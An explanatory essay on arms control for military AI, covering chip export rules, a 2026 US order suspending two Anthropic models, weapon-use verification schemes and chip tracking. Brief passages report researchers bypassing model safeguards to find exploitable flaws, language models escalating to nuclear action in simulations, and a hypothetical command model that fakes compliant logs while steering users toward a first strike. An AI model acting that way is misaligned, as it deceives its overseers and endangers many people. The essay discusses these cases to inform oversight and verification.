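Until November 2026, a Chinese company could avoid American export controls by renting chips in another country. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert by the law firm Wiley, traces this gap to an official opinion from 2009 that selling computing power over a network was not an export. The new rule took effect on 19 November. It requires a licence if an exporter knows that chips will go to a data centre that supplies a large volume of computing power to companies from countries under a US arms embargo, such as China.

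The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 16,000, so the threshold is equivalent to roughly 750 H100s. In favourable conditions, that many could repeat the training of the 2024 model DeepSeek-V3 in about seven weeks. The rule therefore lets Chinese companies rent enough chips to train a model of that size, but not one that competes with today's best.

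The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) justifies its controls on the grounds that AI models trained or run on advanced chips could help design weapons of mass destruction and advanced conventional weapons, or support cyber-espionage. It exempts the software that online shops and social media companies use to recommend products and posts. The bureau also added licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because it sees a high risk that buyers there will pass chips on. Companies headquartered in the United States can still ship chips to their own operations in these countries if they report the shipments.

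### When a model counts as a military export

Most of these American rules are national policy. The main international list of sensitive goods comes from the Wassenaar Arrangement, whose members agree on entries by consensus and then apply them through their own laws. Russia is a member and can therefore block any new control, while China is not a member and so is not bound by the list.

According to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), AI software may need a licence if such a list names it, or if it was "specially designed or modified" to develop, produce or use a listed item, such as a missile. Technical information, which can include training data and trained models, needs a licence if it is "required" for the listed item to reach its controlled performance. States differ in how they interpret both tests.

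A general vision model that can sort parcels or find tanks would normally fail both tests, because nobody designed it for a weapon and a weapon maker could use another model instead. The same model, retrained on pictures of armoured vehicles and fitted to a missile's guidance system, would probably pass. SIPRI suggests looking for signs of intent at each stage of development. The basic learning algorithm reveals little, but labelled training data often show what the developer wants the model to do. Many arms makers collect their own data or commission a special dataset, which makes their models easier to classify. Commercial products that work for a wide range of customers, including armies, are hard to classify.

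Export controls also have limited reach because export lists generally exempt anything "in the public domain", which covers much of what developers publish openly. Models cross borders as data transfers rather than as physical goods that customs officers could inspect, so authorities often have to audit a company's computers to prove a violation. Some companies and researchers do not realise that they are exporters.

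States can also require an export licence for an unlisted item based on who will use it and for what. These "catch-all" controls cover nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and military uses in countries under a UN arms embargo. SIPRI proposes that states agree on further uses that should trigger controls, such as building a model into a fully autonomous weapon. Export decisions would then depend on which uses states had agreed to control. This is one way rules on use and controls on capabilities could support each other.

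The Wassenaar entry on intrusion software shows how hard it is to control a type of software even when states agree that it is dangerous. The 2013 text covered the tools for creating, delivering and directing intrusion software, not the software itself. Security researchers objected that to find and repair flaws they needed the same tools and had to share the same information across borders. In 2017 the members added exemptions for reporting vulnerabilities and responding to attacks. AI models that are good at finding flaws raise the same difficulty, because defenders and attackers make much the same requests of them.

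### The order to Anthropic

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department applied an export control directly to two commercial models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. It ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before transferring either model to foreign nationals or giving them access to it, including the company's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

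The department used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice to a company that it needs a licence for particular transactions. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) says that officials regularly send such letters about chip sales to China, but had never sent one this broad. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that the letter relied partly on a rule against diverting goods to military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The letter treated remote use as an export and covered the models themselves, whereas the Diffusion Rule had covered only weights. An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada sued, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers.

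Officials acted after hearing that researchers had found a way around the safeguards and could use the models to discover unknown security flaws and write code to exploit them. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) disputed how serious this was. The company had seen a demonstration in which the technique found a few minor, known flaws, and said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them too. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process with a basis in law.

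On 26 June the department allowed selected American organisations, including some that run or defend critical infrastructure, to use Mythos 5. It then lifted all the controls, and Anthropic restored general access to Fable 5 on 1 July. DW reports that in return Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to look for and address security risks.

The episode shows that a government can cut off a model within hours if the weights are on a company's own servers. It could not have done this to an open-weight model. The order was also indiscriminate, taking the models away from hospitals and programmers as well as foreign spies. It is unclear whether the order denied an enemy anything, because if Anthropic was right about the other models, an intelligence service could have used one of those instead. The government has not published evidence to the contrary.

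No lasting American rule on weights has followed. The Diffusion Rule created an export category for the unpublished weights of the largest models, but nobody enforced the category, and the bureau deleted it in November. According to the Center for American Progress report *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), officials reportedly completed a "voluntary framework" for the most advanced models in August but did not publish it. The government therefore controls weights through individual orders and private understandings, which other states cannot easily copy or join.

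### Years behind in chips, months behind in models

China is short of computing power. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that a large Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has the capacity of 81,000 H100s, about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, which SpaceX owns in Tennessee. The $3 billion of chips suspected of passing through Malaysia would provide somewhat more capacity than the Huawei data centre, so smuggling on that scale would matter a great deal to China.

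But a developer does not need the largest data centre in the world to train a strong model. In favourable conditions, the chips at Horinger could perform 10²⁶ operations in about two weeks, roughly thirty times what DeepSeek-V3 needed in total. Conditions are less favourable with Chinese chips. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes their software as unstable and poorly documented, and expects Chinese developers to prefer Western chips for some years, though they can train on domestic ones at a higher cost. The Chinese company Meituan says it has already trained a model with a trillion weights on 50,000 domestic chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines this claim.

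The gap in models is much smaller than the gap in chips. Scher and colleagues put the nearest Chinese company about six months behind its American competitors. Epoch AI found in 2025 that the best open-weight models able to run on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the best models of any kind, so anyone with a good gaming computer could use abilities that were state of the art a year earlier.

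A country that is short of chips can still concentrate them on one large training run and learn from what others publish. The shortage will constrain it more when it uses the model, because an intelligence service that runs a million copies can read far more intercepted messages, or probe far more networks, than one that runs ten thousand. Chip controls therefore limit the quality of a rival's best model for less time than they limit how much AI it can use.

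### What happens as costs fall

The number of chips needed for a given job also shrinks every year. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) measured the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill, and found that it has fallen about 13-fold a year. If that continues, a task that costs $1,000 today will cost about $77 in a year and about $6 in two years.

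The real fall in cost may be slower, because developers often make cheap models by training them to imitate larger ones. Such models tend to do better on tests than in other work, according to Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden*, which puts the fall at 5-fold to 10-fold a year. At those rates the $1,000 task would still cost only $10 to $40 after two years. Very small models may also never acquire strong general abilities, however well their developers train them.

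These figures cover only the cost of using a model, which someone must first train. Controls on large numbers of chips can keep an expensive ability from a small group only while it remains expensive. Suppose that searching a company's software for serious flaws costs $100,000 with today's best model. Few criminals would pay that for an uncertain result. If the cost fell 13-fold a year, the same search would cost about $600 in two years for anyone with a suitable model, and by then criminals might well be able to download one.

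### What weapons need

Drones do not need the chips that the American AI rules cover, because the cheap modules that guide them are far less powerful. The United States has separately restricted sales of most electronics to Russia since 2022, but American processors still turn up in Russian drones. Cheap parts that shops sell in large numbers are harder to keep from an army than data-centre chips, which only a few companies buy in bulk.

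Software that ranks targets is similar. Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker point out in *Mind the Gap* (2024) that Gospel and Lavender, which Israel has used to select targets in Gaza, are not foundation models, the large general-purpose models that most proposals for control address. At the time, an American executive order required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, a level almost no model had reached. A much smaller model built for one military task can do that task better than a general-purpose model, and the threshold would never apply to it.

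Khlaaf and colleagues argue that the debate had focused on hypothetical help with biological, chemical and nuclear weapons and neglected the use of AI for surveillance and targeting, which was already killing people. They recommend removing personal information from the training data of commercial models, because it can also help an army identify and track individuals. They also recommend considering whether to separate military systems from commercial models.

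Events have supported much of this argument. The Pentagon ran Claude on classified networks, and Russian developers adapted Llama and Qwen. Compute thresholds prevented neither, and the US government has dropped both the reporting requirement and the export category for model weights. But the paper also treated the link between computing power and dangerous abilities as unproven, and that claim has held up poorly. Two years later, the US government restricted two of the most advanced models because of their hacking abilities. Compute thresholds miss most of today's targeting software, but they can still identify the few developers whose next model is most likely to be dangerous in a new way.

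The proposal on data would also come late, because developers have already published models trained on personal information. An army that wants to track people can also use intercepted calls, drone footage and commercial databases. Removing personal data from the training of future models would make them less useful for surveillance, but it would not disable a system like Lavender.

### How much time controls buy

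Controls delay the spread of AI and do not stop it. The length of the delay depends on the military use. The periods in this table are rough inferences from the gaps in chips and models:

| Military use | What it needs | Likely delay |
|---|---|---|
| Guiding a drone to a target | A small model and a cheap module | Almost none |
| Ranking targets or analysing footage | A few servers and often an open-weight model | Almost none for basic systems; months for the newest language models |
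| Finding and exploiting unknown software flaws | One of the most capable models | Six months to a year |
| Running very large numbers of AI agents for espionage, cyberattacks or weapons research | Many advanced chips in large data centres | Several years for China, if the United States does not license large sales |

A six-month delay can be useful if defenders use the time. The Commerce Department let defenders of critical infrastructure use Mythos 5 before the public could, which gave them a chance to find and fix flaws in their own systems. That head start lasted only days, but governments could arrange a longer one for each new model. No comparable head start is possible against drones, because the enemy already has what it needs to build them.

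China's delay of several years is the strongest evidence for chip controls, but also the most fragile. The delay depends on American licensing policy, which has changed direction several times since 2022. The controls also give China a reason to build an industry that does not need American technology, as Horowitz and Kahn predict. They may therefore shorten the time they remain effective, although Huawei's output suggests they will work until at least 2028.

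States such as Iran and North Korea have no advanced chip industry, so the obstacle to training their own leading model could last much longer for them, but they may not need to train one. If Chinese or American companies keep publishing the weights of models less than a year behind the best, these states can download them and run them on a modest number of chips. How soon they gain a dangerous capability therefore depends less on chip controls than on what Chinese and American developers choose to publish, or what their governments allow.

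## Checking whether rules on use are kept

To check a rule on use, other states have to find out how soldiers operate a weapon. In March 2021 a United Nations report alleged that a Turkish-made Kargu-2 drone had hunted down retreating soldiers in Libya. The head of Turkey's defence industries denied that anyone had used the drone this way, but acknowledged that Turkish systems could do it. Inspecting the drone would not settle the dispute because, as Kallenborn points out in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger* (2025), autonomy may be only a setting.

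Inspecting the software before a war would not help much either. The physicist Altmann (2024), in *Verification Is Possible*, expects armed forces to reject such inspections as far too intrusive. Even if they agreed, soon after the inspectors left they could load a version that attacks on its own. Gubrud (2014), in *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, writes that even clearly written code is hard to interpret, and that a state could deliberately obscure it.

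A ban on all armed uncrewed vehicles would be much easier to check, because inspectors could look for guns, bomb bays and mounting points under the wings. But by 2024 about 40 countries had armed drones, and Altmann does not expect them to give these up soon.

### Declarations and weapon reviews

A government can tell others what its rules are and how it applies them. Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires states to check whether a new weapon would comply with the law of war. The United States has not joined the protocol but conducts its own reviews, as *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) explains. States have no duty to publish the results. A published review could show what testers tried and which limits they set. Because the government would decide what to leave out, the review would expose few secrets, but it would also be weak evidence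 that the government keeps its rules.

Altmann suggests adding a data exchange like the one under the Vienna Document, a European agreement on military transparency. States would give one another photographs and dimensions of each type of remotely operated weapon. Inspectors could compare these with what they see at bases and during manoeuvres, but the data would not reveal a hidden setting.

### Inspecting the controls

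Inspectors could also examine the stations from which people approve attacks. Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, propose standards for them. An operator might have to take one unmistakable action to select a target and another to fire. Physical keys could identify the operator and the responsible commander. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) lists further features inspectors could look for. Operators should be able to see which model and data produced a recommendation and to reject it without disrupting their work. The software should automatically send doubtful cases to a higher level and be unable to start an attack by itself.

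A station with these features gives people a real chance to control attacks, but inspecting it does not show that they use that chance or that the army's other stations have the same features. The inspection could also reveal how good the army's sensors are, although the army could limit this by demonstrating the station with invented data.

Gubrud and Altmann expect large violations to be hard to hide, because powerful autonomous weapons need extensive trials under autonomous control. Their argument is plausible for a new kind of swarm, but much less so for an autonomous mode added to a drone that an army already flies every day.

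### Sealed records of each attack

Since nobody can rule out autonomy in advance, Gubrud and Altmann propose checking attacks afterwards. Their scheme assumes a treaty under which a responsible person must control every attack by a remotely operated weapon. It works like this:

1. The control station records the images shown to the operator, the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and the identities of the operator and commander.
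2. A program converts the recording into a short code called a hash. Changing a single bit of the recording would produce a different hash, and nobody can reconstruct the recording from the hash.
3. A "glass box", a device whose hardware and software are public, stores the hash and the time. The station also sends them to a glass box on the weapon, which records when the weapon fired.
4. A treaty organisation periodically collects the hashes. The army keeps the recordings.
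5. Months later, the organisation asks for certain recordings, which it has chosen at random or because it suspects a breach. It recalculates their hashes and compares them with the stored ones.

If the hashes match, nobody has altered the recording since the attack. The hash on the weapon also shows that it was in contact with the station at the time. Until the army hands over a recording, outsiders learn little except how often its units fire, which the time stamps show.

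An unaltered recording can still be misleading, because the army could film an operator pressing buttons while software made the choice. It could also fly some drones without glass boxes. Gubrud and Altmann therefore propose that states register every remotely operated weapon and let inspectors check the boxes. This would be hard for Russia and Ukraine, which have each fielded more than a million drones.

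Many of these drones also destroy themselves when they attack. Altmann proposes that they send their data to the station just before impact, but jamming can cut that link. The scheme therefore suits large, reusable drones better than the cheap ones. To check the Red Cross's proposed limits on time and area, it would also need different records, such as the limits the commander set and the path the drone flew.

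### How many records inspectors need

Inspectors would not have to watch every recording. Suppose 1 attack in 100 breaks the rule. The probability that 100 randomly chosen records contain no breach is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent, so the inspectors find at least one with a probability of about 63 percent. With 300 records the probability rises to about 95 percent. Rarer breaches require many more records:

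| Share of attacks that break the rule | 100 records | 300 records | 1,000 records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 99% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 63% | 95% | Over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 26% | 63% |

The required number of records hardly depends on the size of the war. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that the United States struck more than 13,000 targets in Iran in 38 days. For a campaign of that size, 300 records would be just over 2 percent of the total.

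These calculations assume that every attack leaves a record and that inspectors recognise every breach they see. If they recognise only half, 300 records give them a 78 percent chance instead of 95. If the army does not record its illegal attacks, inspectors will find nothing no matter how many records they check. Random checks also offer poor protection against an army that follows the rule for years and then uses its autonomous mode in one decisive battle.

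### Who would open the records in wartime

A government at war has good reasons to refuse, since the recordings would show how its operators choose targets and what its sensors miss, and some might be evidence of war crimes. Altmann would let it wait until the information no longer affected the fighting, which he expects to take months but probably not much more than a year. In a war as long as the one in Ukraine, an army may still be using the same tactics after a year.

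Altmann acknowledges that nobody knows whether states would release the originals. A refusal proves little, since an army that obeyed the rule also has secrets to protect. A treaty could count refusal as a violation, but a government losing a war might accept being found in violation.

The records would be more useful to a government that wants to refute a false accusation, and this use would not require a treaty. Altmann suggests that a trusted intermediary could hold the hashes and, when a government decides to publish a recording, confirm that it is genuine.

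### How far the tools exist

Altmann still described the scheme as a concept that needed development and testing eleven years after he and Gubrud first published it. Its parts are ordinary, since armed forces already record remotely controlled attacks and hashing software is widely used. But engineers still have to build the glass boxes and study how an army might cheat.

Rival states could test the method together before they agree on any rule. One of Altmann's models for this is the UK–Norway Initiative, in which the two countries practised verifying the dismantling of a nuclear warhead without revealing its design. In a similar trial, engineers could fit glass boxes to a few unarmed drones and try to fool them. This would show whether the method works, though not whether any army keeps the rule. The participants would reveal little if they used equipment made for the trial.

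Oversight within the United States may produce some of the technology for checking compliance. An amendment in the House Armed Services Committee's *Subcommittee on Cyber, Information Technologies, and Innovation En Bloc Package #1* (2026) would authorise a pilot programme to evaluate commercial tools that verify that a human authorised a consequential action. The programme is meant to protect the Defense Department's security. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) describes Senate bills that would require audit logs, the retention of targeting records and a collection of incident reports. These records would help American investigators, but the bills are not designed to give other countries access to them.

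In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Ted Fujimoto and Jacob Benz of the US Pacific Northwest National Laboratory propose research to develop tools for inspecting AI models. Rivals would agree on which parts of a military system to share, such as its weights, code, training data or logs. They would also monitor the computing power used for military AI and develop safeguards that resist tampering. Monitoring would help only if computing power is closely related to the dangers of military AI, which Fujimoto and Benz present as a hypothesis to test.

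They also find that no current method can verify whether an advanced model will make decisions that lead to catastrophic escalation. In simulations they cite, five language models played national decision-makers. All five escalated to some degree, sometimes suddenly, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear action. Inspectors used neutron detectors under the INF Treaty, but no comparable tool exists for predicting how a model will behave in a crisis.

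States could also attach tamper-resistant devices to the hardware of military AI systems. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) warns that if a device only verifies what a system does, its owner could stop the verification and break the agreement at any moment. A device that blocks forbidden actions would give a stronger guarantee. But the army would have to fight with weapons restricted by a device it could not remove, and engineers would first have to turn the treaty's wording into rules that a device can check.

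### Wreckage and intelligence

An army that shoots down a drone can examine it without the owner's permission. If the drone has no means of receiving commands, Kallenborn considers that strong evidence of autonomy, and Ukrainian technicians reasoned the same way about Russia's V2U. The absence of a specialised AI chip would be strong evidence against autonomy, but the presence of one proves little. A drone with both a receiver and an AI chip is difficult to judge because it could have attacked autonomously or under human control. Some drones also encrypt their data or destroy themselves, which makes them harder to examine.

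A weapon's behaviour can also be evidence that it is acting without direct human control. A drone may react faster than any person could, or a swarm may split into more groups than the available operators could direct. Large numbers alone are not enough, since hundreds of drones can follow routes programmed in advance. Drones adapting together to an event that nobody could have planned for would be stronger evidence.

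Spies and intercepted messages may reveal an order to switch drones to autonomous mode, but using this evidence in public could expose how the accuser got it. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* cites research by Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson, who found that states hesitate to disclose violations when they face this risk.

### When approval is only a formality

An army can pass all these checks even if its operators exercise almost no judgement. Suppose an operator receives 60 target recommendations an hour and approves them all. Working without a break, the operator has one minute for each to study the image, question the source and consider who else might be nearby. If the software is right 90 percent of the time, about six of the 60 targets are wrong, but the log shows human approval for all of them.

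Israeli intelligence officers have described something similar in Gaza. *Israel's reported use of AI in its Gaza war may explain thousands* (Meyer, 2024) summarises their account, which +972 and Local Call first reported. The Lavender system gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how closely they resembled known militants. At one point its list of potential targets had as many as 37,000 names. The officers said they knew Lavender was only about 90 percent accurate, which would mean some 3,700 mistakes on a list that long. They still spent only seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that it was a man. One officer usually took about "20 seconds" and described the human role as a "rubber stamp", according to Longreads (2024).

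The Israeli military denied using AI to identify terrorists and called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence. The Conversation reports that it also said analysts must examine each target independently. The officers are anonymous, and Meyer could not verify their accounts. But their accounts and the military's statement about analysts could both be true, because the statement describes what the rules require and the officers describe what they did. Another Israeli officer had said in 2023 that having a person review every AI-generated target was "not feasible at all".

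Experts interviewed for +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare* stressed that the deaths in Gaza resulted from human decisions, not from machines escaping control. According to the officers, people decided how many errors to accept and how little time to spend checking. A treaty that required only human approval would have permitted this.

The war in Iran raised the same concern on a larger scale. US forces used the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines intelligence and proposes targets. In a sworn statement, a Pentagon official said Maven had helped them strike 2,000 targets within 96 hours. According to Just Security, they reportedly selected more than 1,000 in the first 24 hours, ten times as many as they could have processed before Maven. Al-Monitor (2026) reports that the pace settled at 300 to 500 a day after three weeks.

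A total of a thousand targets a day does not show how long anyone spent on each one. It averages one every 86 seconds, but many officers worked at the same time and may have studied some of the targets long before the war. Even so, witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

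On the first day of that war, an American missile destroyed an elementary school in the Iranian town of Minab and killed about 170 people, most of them children. The building had once belonged to a military base. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026) attributes the strike to old data in Maven and to people who deferred to the software, but officials blamed human error. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* explains that reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt the target. Later reports indicated that commanders had bypassed warnings about the old intelligence. By July 2026 the Pentagon had not publicly completed its investigation.

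Minab is therefore not an established case of AI error, but it illustrates a limit of simple approval logs. The log would look the same whether the officer was misinformed, was in a hurry or had ignored a warning. A recording of everything on the officer's screen could help distinguish these cases.

One way to keep approval from becoming a formality is to require a minimum time for each decision. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) proposes a minimum of five seconds before an autonomous weapon may kill, with exceptions. Inspectors could easily check this from time stamps, but it would allow 720 approvals an hour, and the Israeli officer who called his work a rubber stamp spent 20 seconds on each decision.

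Gubrud and Altmann set a much higher standard, under which the commander would need enough information to tell combatants from civilians without relying on the machine's assessment, and would otherwise have to hold fire. This would make approval meaningful, but armies would lose much of the speed for which they buy such software. None of the Senate bills specifies how much time, information or independence an operator needs.

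Inspectors could also compare how often operators reject recommendations with how often the software is wrong. If it is wrong 10 percent of the time and operators reject 1 recommendation in 1,000, they are probably not checking. But error rates vary with conditions. In early tests, Maven correctly identified 60 percent of tanks, and only 30 percent in snow, while human analysts managed 84 percent. An army would be reluctant to disclose such figures because an enemy could use them to decide when to attack. It could also fake a healthy rejection rate by adding obviously wrong targets to the list.

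### Human control over nuclear launch

Sealed records are of little use for nuclear weapons, because there are no attacks to sample and checking after the first one would be too late. The evidence so far consists mainly of statements. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have endorsed some form of human control, according to the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*. In May 2026 the Trump administration repeated the American promise to keep a human involved in "informing and executing" the president's decision. Russia says that human judgement plays a decisive role but opposes the term "meaningful human control" in international agreements. As of July 2026, the nuclear powers had not agreed on definitions and were not discussing how to put the principle into practice.

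States could support their promises without opening their command systems to outsiders. The European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* (2026) recommends that each state regularly review its own safeguards, checking whether anyone could corrupt the data and whether people can still interrupt automated steps. States could also explain their principles to one another and announce exercises with autonomous systems. A rival would learn that a review had taken place but would have to trust its result.

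Physical measures could provide stronger evidence. If a state stores its warheads away from its missiles, software alone cannot launch an armed missile, and inspectors might be able to confirm the separation without seeing the command system. But a state that fears a surprise attack will want at least some weapons ready to fire.

Even a genuine human decision depends on the information the person is shown. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm and did not report an attack. Sunlight reflected from clouds had triggered the satellite warning. An inspector could have confirmed in advance that an officer reviewed such warnings before they reached the leadership, but not that the officer would be willing to doubt them.

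AI could make disbelief harder. The Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* describes how leaders with only minutes to respond might choose from a menu of options that algorithms had devised. Fujimoto and Benz imagine a command system whose logs show that procedure was followed perfectly, while the model disregards an ally's confirmation and steers its users towards a first strike. If a model can produce misleading logs, even full access to them would not prove that the rules had been kept.

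Nuclear powers may prefer to leave their promises of human control unverified, since an inspection could show an enemy which links to cut to prevent retaliation. Some may also benefit if rivals doubt those promises, because automated launch systems could make nuclear threats more credible. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) found some evidence of this effect, even among policymakers.

### Rules that work without inspectors

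Supporters of use rules can reply that much of the law of war has no inspectors. Gubrud and Altmann note that states regularly respect the bans on expanding bullets, on fragments that X-rays cannot detect, and on blinding lasers, although none of these bans has measures to check compliance. Wan and colleagues examined 128 arms control agreements from 1817 to 2021 and found that nearly 40 percent had no oversight. They consider such agreements fragile, but the figure does not show how many were broken.

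Rules without inspectors work best when breaking them brings little advantage or leaves evidence that others can find. The bans on expanding bullets and blinding lasers meet both conditions. Armies can fight well without these weapons, and a surgeon can recognise the wound from an expanding bullet. Mines also leave evidence, so private organisations can do much of the checking. Gubrud and Altmann regard the Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor, which such organisations run, as the de facto verification system for the landmine treaty.

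Breaches of limits on how long a drone may search or how far it may fly also leave some evidence, because radar can sometimes track the drone. Verification matters more for a rule that a person must approve each strike, because jamming can cut the drone's link to its operator and so gives armies a strong reason to break the rule. But the victim's wounds don't show whether anyone approved the attack.

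## Checking whether limits on chips and models are kept

Other states can check limits on large-scale AI training more easily than rules on how AI is used. Training an advanced model takes thousands of chips, a building to house them and as much electricity as a small town uses, while a soldier who approves a strike leaves little for outsiders to find. But this advantage shrinks as clusters of chips get smaller, and much military AI runs on very few chips.

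To enforce a limit on training, governments have to track new chips, find existing ones, and check what declared chips compute. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how each task changes as the computing power needed for a violation falls. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to fail first.

### Chips with and without a known owner

New chips are the easiest to track because so few companies make them. Inspectors could record every AI chip at the factory and follow it to a monitored data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten consider this technically sufficient for now, since nobody could secretly build a factory for the most advanced chips. As a last resort, governments could halt production. Koopmanschap and Barten do not address whether the countries that host the factories would agree.

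Chips already in use are harder to account for. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. It identified the buildings for just 15 percent, though it looked only for large sites. Further work could probably trace many of the other 4.5 million chips, but on the order of a million might still have no known owner. That number is a rough upper limit on the size of a secret cluster.

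### Satellites and electricity

Satellites can photograph a data centre under construction. Infrared images can suggest that one is in use, because constant work and cooling keep its temperature steady all day. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2025) think states could have both methods ready within a year. But they doubt that images can show whether a data centre is training AI models.

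The best way to recognise a data centre from above is by its cooling equipment, which becomes less conspicuous as the cluster gets smaller. Koopmanschap and Barten measure clusters by the number of H100 chips with the same computing power:

| Size of cluster | Power | Appearance | Data centres worldwide with at least this much power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 chips | 10 MW | Large water-cooled chillers, unusual for a building of its size | 335 to 1,325 |
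| 1,000 chips | 1 MW | Usually air-cooled, and harder to distinguish | More than for 10 MW, but at most 30,000 |
| 100 chips | 0.1 MW | Fits in a 12-metre container with no noticeable external cooling | 10,000 to 30,000 |

The counts come from a 2023 estimate and have probably risen since. Satellites reliably find sites above about 10 MW if nobody tries to hide them. This threshold comes from a single analysis of public information, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. If an operator tries to hide a site, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out secret clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

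Electricity companies could report customers with unusually high and steady consumption. This works for a cluster that draws 10 MW, but one that draws 0.1 MW looks like any of millions of medium-sized businesses. This reporting also requires help from the host government, which may itself be cheating.

Rivals already collect most of what satellite images reveal. Treaties from SALT I to New START forbade the parties from interfering with each other's monitoring. Sharing electricity records would reveal more, because these could also show how much power military bases and arms factories use.

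### Registers and location checks

A register of chips and their owners is of little use if the chips can move unnoticed. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) assess ten checks that could start within about a year. They wrote for American export officials but expect the same methods to help with international agreements.

Hendrycks and colleagues also propose one of the most promising checks, which uses signal times to limit where a chip can be. A server at a known place sends the chip a message, and the chip signs its reply with its own secret key. Signals travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre. If a server in Singapore receives the reply 4 milliseconds after sending its message, the signal has travelled at most 800 kilometres in total, so the chip is within 400 kilometres and cannot be in China. A slow reply is much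 weaker evidence of the chip's location, because ordinary networks also cause delays, so officials would need servers near all the main data centres.

Engineers have built a basic version of location checks for the H100, and Nvidia is developing its own. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the chip software would cost less than $1 million and the servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. The US Congress is considering a Chip Security Act that would require these checks on exported AI chips. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's requirements "potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said Nvidia's staff had told him privately that the company could meet them. Nvidia did not confirm this.

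Avellar and Grunewald rate location checks on chips as highly effective, while Scher and Thiergart warn that current chips are probably not secure enough to prevent tampering. These judgements are compatible, because a check that makes smuggling more expensive may still fail against a government with skilled engineers. The check also works only when a chip is switched on and connected to the network, so it cannot locate chips in a warehouse or on an isolated military network.

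Inspectors could instead choose serial numbers at random and ask the owners to deliver those chips within 24 to 48 hours. Avellar and Grunewald suggest American embassies as collection points, but a treaty would probably need a joint office. The burden on owners would be small, since data centres already replace faulty chips. As with records of attacks, a few hundred random requests would probably reveal a breach that affected 1 chip in 100. However, these checks would miss any chip that a government had kept off the register.

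Neither check reveals what a chip computes. The register is more sensitive, because a rival can learn from it how much computing power a country has and at which addresses, and could use it as a list of targets in a war.

### Inspectors inside the data centre

Inspectors on site can compare serial numbers with the register, see how the chips are connected and look for undeclared equipment. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a feasibility review, rates such inspections as feasible today, but they take a lot of labour and show only what is there on the day of the visit. More thorough versions, with continuous monitoring and tests that destroy sample chips, are not yet feasible.

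Inspectors also have to make sure the equipment is real. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to the indictment, the men had replaced servers already sent to China with non-working replicas that carried copied labels. Avellar and Grunewald therefore advise inspectors to check that the machines run.

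Video would be a cheaper way to check. Data centres already have security cameras, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes using them to check that nobody moves the chips or tampers with monitoring equipment. An inspector could also remotely direct an employee carrying a camera through the building. AI can now generate convincing live video, so the inspector would have to make unexpected requests, such as asking the employee to hold up a code.

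Inspecting declared sites would not expose a secret one. The International Atomic Energy Agency missed Iraq's secret nuclear programme in the 1980s partly because it mostly inspected known facilities. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows a member to demand an inspection of any site in another member state at short notice, and the host may not refuse. An AI agreement could include the same right, but no member of the Chemical Weapons Convention has ever used it.

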